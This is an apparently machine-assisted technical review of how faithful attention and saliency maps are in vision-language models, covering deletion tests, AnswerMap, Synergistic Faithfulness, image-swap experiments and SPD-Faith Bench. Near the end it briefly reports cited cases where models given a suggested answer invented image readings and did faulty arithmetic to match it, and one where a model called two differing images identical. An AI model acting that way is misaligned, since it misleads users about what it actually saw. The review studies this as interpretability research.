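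Deletion = ∫₀¹ *f*(*I* \ *I*ₖ, *T*) d*k*

Insertion = ∫₀¹ *f*(*I*∅ ∪ *I*ₖ, *T*) d*k*

Each integral is the model's average confidence over the whole process, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

Occlusion uses the same kind of change to make a map. The software covers one cell of the image with grey, records how much the model's confidence falls, and uncovers the cell before moving on to the next. An eight-by-eight grid takes 65 runs of the model, one for the intact image and one for each cell.

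A region is necessary for an answer if removing it from an otherwise intact image changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer from that region alone. Occlusion tests whether single cells are necessary, deletion tests whether a growing group of cells is necessary, and insertion tests whether a growing group is sufficient. If the question is whether Japan's bar is taller than its neighbour's, each bar is necessary and neither is sufficient.

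### An answer printed twice

The opposite happens when an image contains the answer twice. Suppose a photographed receipt shows the total, 40.00, at the top and again at the bottom, and the model must output the total. Its confidence in "40.00" is 0.95 if at least one copy is visible and 0.05 if both are hidden.

| What the model sees | Confidence in "40.00" |
|---|---|
| The whole receipt | 0.95 |
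| Everything except the top copy | 0.95 |
| Everything except the bottom copy | 0.95 |
| Everything except the two copies | 0.05 |
| Only the top copy | 0.95 |
| Only the bottom copy | 0.95 |

Occlusion gives both copies of the answer a score of zero, because either copy is enough for the model to answer correctly when the other is covered. Its map is therefore blank in the only two places that contain the answer, even though at least one of them must be visible. SHAP would give each copy 0.45, because it averages over the orders in which the copies can be added, and whichever comes first raises the confidence by 0.9 while the other adds nothing.

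Deletion scores can also be misleading here. Suppose the receipt has ten patches and the model used only the top copy. One map ranks the top copy first and the unused bottom copy last. The model's confidence averages 0.86 over the ten removals, which is a very poor deletion score. Another map ranks both copies first and scores 0.14, which is very good. Both maps have an insertion score of 0.95, since the top copy is enough from the first step. The first map correctly shows what the model used, but it does much worse on deletion than the second, which includes a copy the model did not use.

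A map that highlights only one of the two copies is the better choice for someone asking what the model read, but someone asking what would have to be removed for the answer to change needs a map that highlights both. Researchers use "faithful" in both senses, and those who report a deletion score have in effect chosen the second. The same difficulty arises inside the model, where blocking the heads that normally read a letter left most answers intact because other tokens held copies of it.

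An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use a region. Removing cells in groups would help, but a grid of 64 cells has 2,016 pairs, and even testing all of them could miss evidence that appears in three places.

### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that avoids the problem of the two receipts' totals by testing sufficiency. The software cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands. It shows each band to the model alone, without the rest of the image, and asks whether the thing in question is present. It ignores the text of the reply and uses the logits of "yes" and "no" to compute

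*p* = exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) / (exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) + exp(*z*ₙₒ))

A cell's score is the product of the scores of its row and its column:

*M*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ(row) × *p*ⱼ(column)

The method scores each cell by multiplying its row's score by its column's score. If two rows score 0.9 and 0.1 and two columns score 0.8 and 0.2, the four cells get 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. A full map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. The method also works on closed models because it needs only the probabilities of two words, and the researchers ran it on GPT-6-sol through its API.

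On the receipt, both rows with a copy of the total would get a high score, which occlusion failed to produce. But if one copy is at the top left and the other at the bottom right, two rows and two columns score highly, and the map also colours the empty top right and bottom left corners. The method finds which rows and columns contain the target, but not which row goes with which column. *AnswerMap* acknowledges this.

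A more basic difficulty is that the model is asked a new question about each strip, whereas it gave its original answer when given the whole image. For questions about writing in photographs, the prompt even puts the original question in the place of an object and asks whether that question is "present" in the strip. The map does depend on the image, because whatever the model expects from language alone raises or lowers every strip's score equally and can't move the peak. With a blank image, the map came out flat. The paper argues that this guarantees reliance on the image, but it doesn't show that the original answer relied on it. A model could have memorised Japan's internet speed and still recognise Japan's bar in a strip.

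### Two tests of the strip maps

To check whether the answer depended on the highlighted region, the researchers ran a deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B. They put every map on the same eight-by-eight grid, covered the image with grey in the eight highest-scoring cells, and asked the question again. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the intact image. The table shows the percentage of those answers that changed on TextVQA and on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations.

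| Map that chose the covered cells | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Rules of Chefer and colleagues | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, attention did better than random cells but much worse than the rules that combine it with gradients. On GQA, covering the most attended cells changed fewer answers than covering random ones, perhaps because much of the attention went to sinks in the background. Even with AnswerMap, 47 per cent of the TextVQA answers and 78 per cent of the GQA answers did not change. In some of those cases the map presumably missed the evidence. In others the evidence may have been in several places, or the model may have made a good guess without it.

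The other test measures how well the map agrees with where the model points. The researchers asked the model to point to a described object, then calculated the probability that the map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell, so guessing gives 0.5. On 800 descriptions, AnswerMap scored 0.824, or 0.853 when the researchers combined a grid of three bands in each direction with a grid of five, using the same amount of computation. The rules of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.656, occlusion 0.649 and best-layer attention 0.380.

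*AnswerMap* goes too far in concluding that attention fails both tests. On the eight-billion-parameter version of the same model, best-layer attention scored 0.634 on agreement, well below AnswerMap's 0.823 but clearly above chance. It was the strongest rival listed for that model. The poor deletion result for attention comes from one small model, since the researchers compared AnswerMap only with occlusion and random cells when they tested deletion on the three larger models.

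Several choices in the set-up favour AnswerMap. The agreement test compares the map with the model's reply when asked to locate a phrase. AnswerMap, unlike an attention map, is itself made up of the model's replies about whether that phrase is present. High agreement therefore shows that two ways of questioning the model give consistent results, but it is little evidence of what an earlier answer depended on.

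The common grid is also the default for AnswerMap and occlusion. A finer map that marks a thin line of text loses detail when the software averages it into cells an eighth of the image wide. The researchers chose the attention layer that best located described objects, then used it for reading text, although the most useful layer can change with the task. They blame attention sinks for the low scores but did not try a map with the sinks removed, such as Zhang and colleagues' map, which would be a stronger comparison. The test also put localisation heads at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the heads afresh for each image instead of selecting them in advance.

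The 200 examples used to select the attention layer were among the 800 used to score agreement, which could only help attention. The default of eight bands wasn't the most favourable setting, since six gave better agreement on a smaller sample.

None of this explains the result for occlusion, which uses the same grid and four times as many runs. On the three larger models, AnswerMap led occlusion on deletion by only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, far too little to rank them. It is safer to conclude that the two maps made by running the model on altered images were better at identifying regions the answers depended on than the maps computed from its internals. This is unsurprising for occlusion, which scores cells by covering them, as the test does.

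The researchers also used the map to choose where to crop the image, as Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues had done with attention. Adding the crop raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on TextVQA from 91.6 to 92.4 per cent, while adding a random crop lowered it to 89.0. In the paper's summary, the researchers highlight that the crop corrected half of the model's wrong answers, but there were only 42 of these, and a random crop corrected 38 per cent of them.

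In a more informative experiment, on invented objects, they asked whether a named object was in a photograph and looked at the cases where the model said yes. When the object was there, covering the map's region changed 41.0 per cent of the answers, against 1.4 per cent for a random region. When the object wasn't there, the figures were 69.5 and 11.2 per cent. The wrong answers therefore also depended on particular parts of the image, perhaps on something that resembled the object, so a region can cause an answer without being evidence for it.

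### When the attended region matters

The results above are averages over many images, and attention may be faithful for some images and not for others. *AnswerMap* cites Song, Wang and colleagues' *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026) as finding that faithfulness varies with the input and that often no single attended region is necessary. No single region would be necessary for the receipt with two totals, even if the model attended to exactly the right places, or for a question the model can answer without looking at the image. Telling these cases apart would require covering all the attended regions together and also showing each one alone.

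*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports a much larger effect in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with an added trained module. The model first writes a sub-question about something it needs to check in the image. The module, which has 32 trainable query vectors, attends to the image based on that sub-question and inserts the resulting vectors into the model's sequence before reasoning continues. On V*, masking the regions to which the module attended most reduced accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent. Masking the same number of random regions reduced it to 77.7 per cent.

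That is strong evidence that the masked regions contained the information needed to answer the questions, but weaker evidence that the module's attention shows how the model reached its answers. Training rewarded the module for matching a map from a separate image-text model, provided the final answer was correct, so the module learned to attend where that other model would locate the subject of the sub-question. In V*, the evidence is usually a small detail, and masking it would lower almost any model's accuracy, including that of a model without the module. Zhu and colleagues could check this by applying the same masks to the original Qwen model. If it lost about as much accuracy, the masks would mainly show where the evidence was in the photograph.

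The result also provides little evidence about ordinary attention maps, because this map comes from an added component. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* reports that masking the top 30 per cent of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points in three unmodified model families.

In a study of pain in sheep, the attention looked just as convincing and had almost no effect. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, built a classifier that finds the eyes, ears and nose in a photograph of a sheep's face and predicts one of three pain levels. Each facial region attends to four short clinical phrases, such as a description of ears rotated backwards. The attention here runs from parts of the image to text, so it doesn't produce a heat map over the image, but people would read it in much the same way. The region's vector becomes

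*z* = *h* + *γu*

where *h* represents its appearance, *u* is the mixture of phrases it attended to, and *γ* is a learned gate between 0 and 1. If the phrases were useless, one would expect training to close the gate. It stayed open, at 0.411 on average, and the attention was neatly organised by region.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed one phrase at a time from a region's attention and measured how much the score of the predicted pain level changed. It changed by about 0.0001, while the scores ranged from about 1 to 10. The phrase with the largest effect agreed with the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 regions.

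Removing a single phrase could have missed a real effect, just as covering one total on the receipt does. But removing the whole attention pathway also had little effect. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true pain levels beyond chance, fell by 0.010, much less than it varied between parts of the data. This was because each region gave close to a quarter of its attention to each of its four phrases, whatever the image showed. The mixture *u* was therefore nearly the same vector every time, and letting it through did not hurt the model's performance. The neat pairing of regions with phrases came from a fixed mask that let each region attend only to phrases about itself, such as eyes to phrases about eyes.

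They next built a version whose predictions had to depend on the phrases. It predicts pain only from eight scores for facial states, such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye. With training labels for each facial state, the scores identified the correct state 80.1 per cent of the time. Without those labels, this fell to 10.9 per cent, but the pain predictions were as good as before. The predictions of the version trained without labels depended on the score called "ear rotated", even though that score had little to do with rotated ears.

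Chest X-rays allow a stricter comparison, because experts can mark the relevant area and researchers can edit it. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues kept only the questions where editing the marked area affected the model's answer. They then tested eleven mapping methods, which often missed the evidence the model had used. However, this design excludes questions where the model relied on something the experts didn't mark, which is where a faithful map would be most useful.

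### What the cover does to the image

A photograph with eight grey squares is unlike most images a model saw in training, so the model's answer may change just because the picture is strange. The usual control is to repeat the test with random cells covered. In the AnswerMap experiment, this changed 8.2 per cent of TextVQA answers, which suggests that grey squares alone have a limited effect. But most random cells fall on walls, sky and pavement, so they rarely test what happens when a square covers part of a shop sign and turns one word into another. A better control would cover a sign unrelated to the question.

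The researchers sorted the correct answers by whether they changed when the whole image was replaced with grey. Some didn't change, so the model could produce them without any visual information. Covering AnswerMap's region, an eighth of the image, still changed 22.0 per cent of these answers in Qwen3-VL-4B and 31.1 per cent in the eight-billion-parameter version, while covering random cells changed about 2 per cent. The model may have switched answers because it read what was left of a partly covered word, or some other text nearby. The region clearly affected the answer in these cases, but the model may not have needed its original content to answer correctly.

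The result can also depend on how the region is covered. On TextVQA, blurring the region changed 54.0 per cent of answers and greying it changed 53.4 per cent. Both make small writing illegible. On a bar chart, however, they could give opposite results. If the software paints Japan's bar white, Japan seems to have no data. If it paints the whole column grey, the model may treat the column as a bar that reaches the top of the chart and answer "100". A blur softens the bar's edges but leaves its height readable, so the answer may stay at "40", and a researcher who used only the blur would conclude that the bar was unimportant.

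Sufficiency tests have a similar weakness, because a region shown alone may lack the context needed to recognise it. When the researchers cut the image into 40 strips each way instead of eight, AnswerMap's value at the model's own point fell from 1.14 to 0.22 standard deviations above the map's average, because the strips had become too thin for the model to recognise the target. A low score can therefore mean that a strip is irrelevant or that it is too narrow.

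Redrawing Japan's bar at 60 megabits per second avoids most of these problems, because the chart still looks normal. An answer of "60" is also more informative than just a different answer, since an edit that merely disrupts the model could produce any number. Such edits are easy when researchers have the data behind a chart. They are harder for photographs, where replacing a clay tennis court with grass also changes the light and the ball marks. Nobody has made such edits for most of the benchmarks that researchers use to compare saliency maps.

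### Scoring the image and the question together

Deletion and insertion change the image while the question stays the same. Ky and colleagues argue that this makes both tests unreliable for vision-language models, since the question alone may contain enough information for the answer. In the extreme case, the model is fully confident with or without the image. Removing patches then never lowers its confidence, so even a perfect map gets the worst possible deletion score of 1. In the insertion test, confidence is already 1 before any patch is restored, so every map, even a random one, gets a perfect score.

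Ky and colleagues give the example of the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They used a human-drawn box as an ideal map, and the model's confidence hardly changed as they removed the boxed area. They count this as a failure of the deletion test. But a human-drawn box is ideal only in being plausible. If the model answers yes because people usually ask about things that are there, the racket had no influence on the answer, and a map that highlights it should score poorly. Their argument is stronger for cases where the model did use the racket but would have given the same answer without it.

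Ky and colleagues also ranked the explanation methods by how well their scores for image patches did in the removal and restoration tests, and again by how well their scores for question words did. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.06, practically zero. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions are supposed to require the image, it was 0.50. Ky and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that the tests no longer work. The orders could also differ because some methods are good at scoring patches and bad at scoring words.

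Their replacement, Synergistic Faithfulness, removes or restores patches and words together. If *T*ₖ is the top fraction *k* of words and *T*∅ a question with every word masked, then for each *k* they compute

*S*(removal) = *f*(*I* \ *I*ₖ, *T* \ *T*ₖ) − *f*(*I* \ *I*ₖ, *T*) − *f*(*I*, *T* \ *T*ₖ) + *f*(*I*, *T*)

*S*(restoration) = *f*(*I*∅ ∪ *I*ₖ, *T*∅ ∪ *T*ₖ) − *f*(*I*∅ ∪ *I*ₖ, *T*∅) − *f*(*I*∅, *T*∅ ∪ *T*ₖ) + *f*(*I*∅, *T*∅)

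The final score is the mean of the two quantities, each averaged over all values of *k*. The restoration formula takes the confidence gained by restoring patches and words together, then subtracts the gain from restoring the patches alone and the gain from restoring the words alone, which leaves the gain due to their combination.

Three invented cases show how the removal formula behaves when a map has correctly picked out the patches and words that matter:

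| Model's confidence | Both needed | Either one is enough | Only the words matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patches removed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Words removed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both removed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *S*(removal) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The formula works well when the model needs both the image and the question, and it gives no credit for patches when only the words matter. The middle column is a problem because it is the redundancy case that Ky and colleagues set out to solve. A map that highlights the redundant evidence scores −0.8. A map that highlights irrelevant patches and words scores higher, at 0, because the confidence stays at 0.9 throughout. The metric measures how much a model combines its inputs in the parts that a map highlights. When both inputs give the model the same information, a faithful map should reveal no such combination,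 so its score will be low.

Ky and colleagues used three benchmarks designed to make it harder for models to answer from the text alone. They acknowledge that models can still do so on one of them, RePOPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image.

They checked their formula against the Shapley Interaction Index, a measure from game theory of how much two players achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. On 200 examples, the rank correlation was 0.92, and their formula took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. They could compute the index only by merging patches and words into a few large groups. The agreement shows that the formula approximates the index well, but the index treats the middle column the same way and may not be the right measure of faithfulness.

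Ky and colleagues scored eight methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B:

| Method | Synergistic Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 |
| Rollout | 0.101 |
| Rules of Chefer and colleagues | 0.099 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.081 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 |
| Random scores | 0.073 |

AttnLRP distributes the output score backwards through the network, with special rules for attention. LLaVA-CAM and the Token Activation Map are recent methods designed for vision-language models. Ranking patches and words at random doesn't result in a score of zero, because the test eventually removes all of them, including the important ones, whatever the ranking.

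The top three methods all use attention, and they still outperformed the bottom two after Ky and colleagues accounted for differences between models and datasets. The order among the top three means little, since their scores are within 0.003 of each other and scores for single examples vary by more than 0.1. Ky and colleagues suggest that the bottom two act like object detectors, highlighting what a person expects to see without showing how the model combines the image with the question.

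The order was very different in the AnswerMap experiment, where covering the cells chosen by the Token Activation Map changed 33.2 per cent of TextVQA answers and covering those chosen by rollout changed 9.5 per cent, hardly more than covering random cells did. Here, rollout is nearly at the top and the Token Activation Map is close to random. The two experiments used different models and also scored different things. Synergistic Faithfulness combines a method's ranking of patches and its ranking of words into one score, so rollout may score well because it chooses the right words in the question. A rollout heat map shows only the ranking of patches, and the combined score doesn't reveal how good that ranking is.

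## Does a well-placed map mean that the model reasoned correctly?

An answer can depend on the highlighted region and still be wrong, or be right for reasons the viewer doesn't suspect. When ChartGemma's map highlighted Shanghai but the model answered "Beijing", Dong and Crisan concluded from the map that the model had found the right place and failed at a later step. Researchers have since measured how often well-placed attention and correct answers occur together.

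### Sharp attention and correct answers

People tend to trust an answer more when the attention map has one compact bright spot. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* tests this intuition on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The test set has 3,090 questions: 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE about whether an object is in a photograph, 1,000 on counting, 1,000 on spatial relations and 90 that are open-ended.

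For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention over all heads and answer tokens, then rescaled the weights on the image patches to add up to one. They measured sharpness with the entropy formula that Kang and colleagues had applied to clusters of patches, but computed it over single patches. Lower entropy means more concentrated attention.

To measure fragmentation, the researchers took the most attended patches, which together held 30 per cent of the attention, and counted the separate groups they formed.

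Neither measure predicted whether the answer was correct. The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for fragmentation, and both 95 per cent confidence intervals lay within 0.05 of zero. The researchers also trained a classifier on eleven features of the attention, using the true labels. It was right 52 to 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

These measures describe the shape of the attention but not its location, so a map with a single bright spot on an attention sink counts as perfectly focused. Some POPE questions are about objects that aren't in the photograph, so there is no right region to focus on. The study therefore gives strong reason to distrust sharp maps, but weaker reason to distrust well-placed ones.

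The attention maps did carry some information about whether an answer was correct. The researchers trained a small neural network on the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA and measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The network reached 0.725 on POPE, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values, reached 0.956 from a single hidden state. The table compares simpler signals with the hidden-state probe on the same questions.

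| Signal (AUROC on POPE) | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and fragmentation of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Probing hidden states is not always the best method. In PaliGemma, the probe did worse than sampling ten answers. A simpler linear probe on LLaVA's hidden states scored only 0.620, lower than the network trained on attention. In a companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the probes scored between 0.721 and 0.852 on TextVQA and VQAv2 (a set of general questions about photographs), but the model's own confidence scored higher in three of six comparisons.

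A probe can also detect information about correctness in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. Switching off the five neurons that mattered most to the probe lowered LLaVA's accuracy on object identification by 8.3 percentage points, but switching off the top ten in PaliGemma or Qwen2-VL changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

### Why attention can be necessary and still say little

Attention still mattered in the masking test mentioned earlier, where hiding the most attended 30 per cent of patches lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8.2 points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. These drops are relative to the intact image, so some of the loss may come simply from hiding nearly a third of the picture. Even if all of it came from hiding the attended content, the correlations could still be zero.

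Suppose a model attends to the dog when answering each of 100 questions about dogs, and gets 70 right. Hiding the dog would make many of those 70 answers wrong, so the attention is necessary. But the model attends to the dog just as much in the 30 cases it gets wrong, so its attention can't show which answers to trust.

PaliGemma provides a real example. It was shown a dog with a collar and asked, "Is the dog wearing a collar?" Its attention formed a single compact spot on the dog, but it answered "No". The researchers applied the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. The score for "Yes" rose over the first ten layers, but by layer 14 "No" was clearly ahead. In another example, LLaVA's attention formed three spots on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

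The feed-forward parts of each layer, which an attention map does not show, help explain how this happens. The researchers measured how much these parts and attention each added to the correct token's lead over competing tokens, at the layer where visual information had the most effect. The feed-forward parts accounted for 82.1 per cent of the growth in that lead in LLaVA, 68.2 per cent in Qwen2-VL and 47.6 per cent in PaliGemma.

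The meaning of scattered attention also depends on the question. In about 15 per cent of the LLaVA failures that the researchers examined, attention was compact and on the relevant object. In about 22 per cent of the correct cases it was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" Pooling different types of question could hide a link between the shape of attention and correct answers that exists for only one type. But pooling can't be the whole explanation, because the shape of attention also failed to predict correct answers on POPE alone, where every question is about an object.

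All three models are old and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers accept that attention and correctness may be more closely linked in larger models.

### The right evidence behind a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured where models attended when answering questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. People had drawn boxes around the evidence for each question. In the deeper layers, the models attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when they answered incorrectly.

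Liu and colleagues also compared layers by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random evidence patch receives more attention than a random patch elsewhere. On 100 TextVQA examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers scored 0.84 on average and its best four scored 0.92. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.80. The best layers were in the middle of LLaVA but closer to the end of Qwen2.5-VL.

"Seeing" overstates what attention shows, because a model can attend to a line of print without being able to read it. In the earlier cropping experiments, enlarging the attended region often corrected the answer. Liu and colleagues instead dimmed the low-scoring parts of the image, without enlarging anything. They averaged the maps from the best tenth of the layers, replaced each isolated peak (a patch with more than ten times the score of every neighbour) with the average of its neighbours, and blurred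 the result. They then multiplied the brightness of each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is its score on the map from 0 to 1, so a pixel with a score of 0 became half as bright and one with a score of 1 stayed the same.

Across eight models, this raised the share of answers that matched the reference exactly by an average of 5.67 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 73.4 to 78.4 per cent and Gemma-3-27B from 69.3 to 75.3. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, from 38.5 to 49.6. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues gave them maps made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains in those models therefore don't show that their own attention had picked out the evidence.

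Darkening the background adds no detail to the evidence, so if it corrects an answer, the model could probably have read the evidence in the original image. But Liu and colleagues also changed the prompt, telling the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. That instruction could turn a correct paraphrase into an exact match. They tested another prompt that asked the model to focus on the relevant evidence, and it made little difference, but that prompt didn't restrict the model to words from the picture. The mask also mattered, since leaving out the blurring lowered the score by 5.1 points.

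*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares correct and incorrect answers in models that do part of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. It divides the answer's attention to the marked region by its attention to background areas of the same size. In one model, Monet, this ratio peaked at about 1.6, so the answer favoured the right region, but the curves for correct and incorrect answers overlapped. The location of the attention therefore failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, as its sharpness had in the other study.

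Hidden states may help identify the step that failed. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) describes classifiers that use them to sort a model's errors into failures of perception and of factual knowledge. The hidden states of image tokens worked best for judging perception, and those at the end of the prompt worked best for judging factual knowledge. Dong and Crisan had tried to make a similar distinction from the map alone.

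### Why another study put attention below chance

The high scores for evidence seem to contradict *AnswerMap*, where attention in Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.380 at its best layer, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Several differences could explain the conflict.

One difference between the studies is the model, since attention scored above chance in the larger version of Qwen3-VL, and *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) confirms that the layers whose attention locates objects vary between models. The tasks differed too. Liu and colleagues compared attention with boxes that people had drawn around text, while the AnswerMap researchers compared it with the spot where the model pointed to a described object. The AnswerMap researchers used a single unfiltered layer, but Liu and colleagues averaged several good layers and removed isolated peaks before making their highlights.

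AnswerMap attributes the low score to attention sinks, but a few sinks can't lower it that much, because the measure depends only on the order of the patches. If an image has 256 patches and only four sinks receive more attention than the target, the target still scores 0.98. A score of 0.380 means that, on average, well over half of the image received more attention than the target.

The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. The last layer scored 0.464, higher than the layer labelled best, so the researchers must have chosen the "best" layer by a criterion other than this score. Another layer of Qwen3-VL-4B might have scored higher still, so the result doesn't show that attention in this model fails to locate objects.

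### Swapping the image after the model has reasoned

When a model writes out its reasoning, the final answer can depend on the text it has written as well as on the image. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested this with 800 pairs of similar images, mostly diagrams, charts and geometry problems. Within each pair, the same question has a different answer for each image. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replaced the image with its partner and let the model continue.

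In a second version, the user sent a new message asking the model to check the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the new image. The "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | New image from the start | Swapped after reasoning | Swapped, and the user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
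| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

All 15 open models that Shi and colleagues tested did worse after the image was swapped. Accuracy fell as the models kept more of their earlier reasoning. The models often write such sentences unprompted, and swapping the image at one of them gave similar or worse results.

The experiment shows that the answer can follow the written reasoning even when the current image contradicts it. This doesn't mean that the original reasoning ignored the image, since the image doesn't change in ordinary use and a model has good reason to rely on what it has already written. A map made at the answer token would cover the new image, even though the answer would often be based on the old one.

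Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of request to how much attention the model pays to the image. In layer 55 of the largest Thinking model, their attention score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own sentence, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's message. Two layers later, however, the score reached 1.20 in the first case and 1.21 in the second, although accuracy was 34.1 per cent in the first and 85.4 per cent in the second. The amount of attention in a single layer can therefore be a poor guide to whether the model will use what it attends to.

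Attention still affected accuracy. Doubling the attention weights on image tokens throughout Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6 to 54.8 per cent. Accuracy was higher, at 67.5 per cent, after a request from the user, which suggests that the request did more than increase attention.

### The right region and the wrong description

*SPD-Faith Bench* tests written descriptions on 3,000 pairs of photographs. The researchers recoloured, moved or removed objects in one photograph of each pair, then asked twelve models about the differences. On pairs with two to five changes, GLM-4.5V scored 92.5 for detecting differences but 58.3 for describing them faithfully.

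The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the model detected the changes and misreported them. The first score measures how close the model's count of changes is to the true number. The second is the share of its described changes that match real ones, as judged by GPT-4o. If three objects changed and the model names three others, it gets a perfect first score and a second score of zero, without having detected any of the changes.

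Individual cases provide better evidence. In one pair of photographs, the attention maps covered the food that differed, but the model wrote that the images were identical. The researchers also compared attention with the Token Activation Map for a bus that a model wrongly called purple. Attention covered the image broadly, while the activation for "purple" was scattered. These cases are illustrations, and the paper doesn't count how often such mismatches occur.

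### What a map can add to written reasoning

Written reasoning can also be unreliable. In other examples from *SPD-Faith Bench*, models given a suggested answer invented readings from the image and did faulty arithmetic to reach that answer. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that models reconsider the image less often as their reasoning goes on, while remarks questioning the reasoning become more frequent until about halfway through. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) describes cases where the final answer may follow misleading text even though the image still supports a different answer.

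A map can help check particular statements. The experiment with Qwen3.5-4B showed that the heads that track visual evidence may single it out only while the model is stating a visual fact. So if a model writes "Japan's bar reaches 40", the useful map is the one for those words. If these heads attended only to the legend while the model wrote them, a reader has reason to doubt the statement and could test it by changing the bar. The map alone doesn't prove that the model invented the statement, because it may have read the bar earlier.

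A map that highlights the red bar at those words is weaker evidence that the statement is correct, because the model may have misread the bar or remembered the number. The map also can't show whether the model used the statement afterwards. To test this, one could let the model write that the bar reaches 40, replace the chart with one in which it reaches 60, and ask for the answer. If the model answers "40", it used its earlier statement, even if the map for the answer highlights the new bar.
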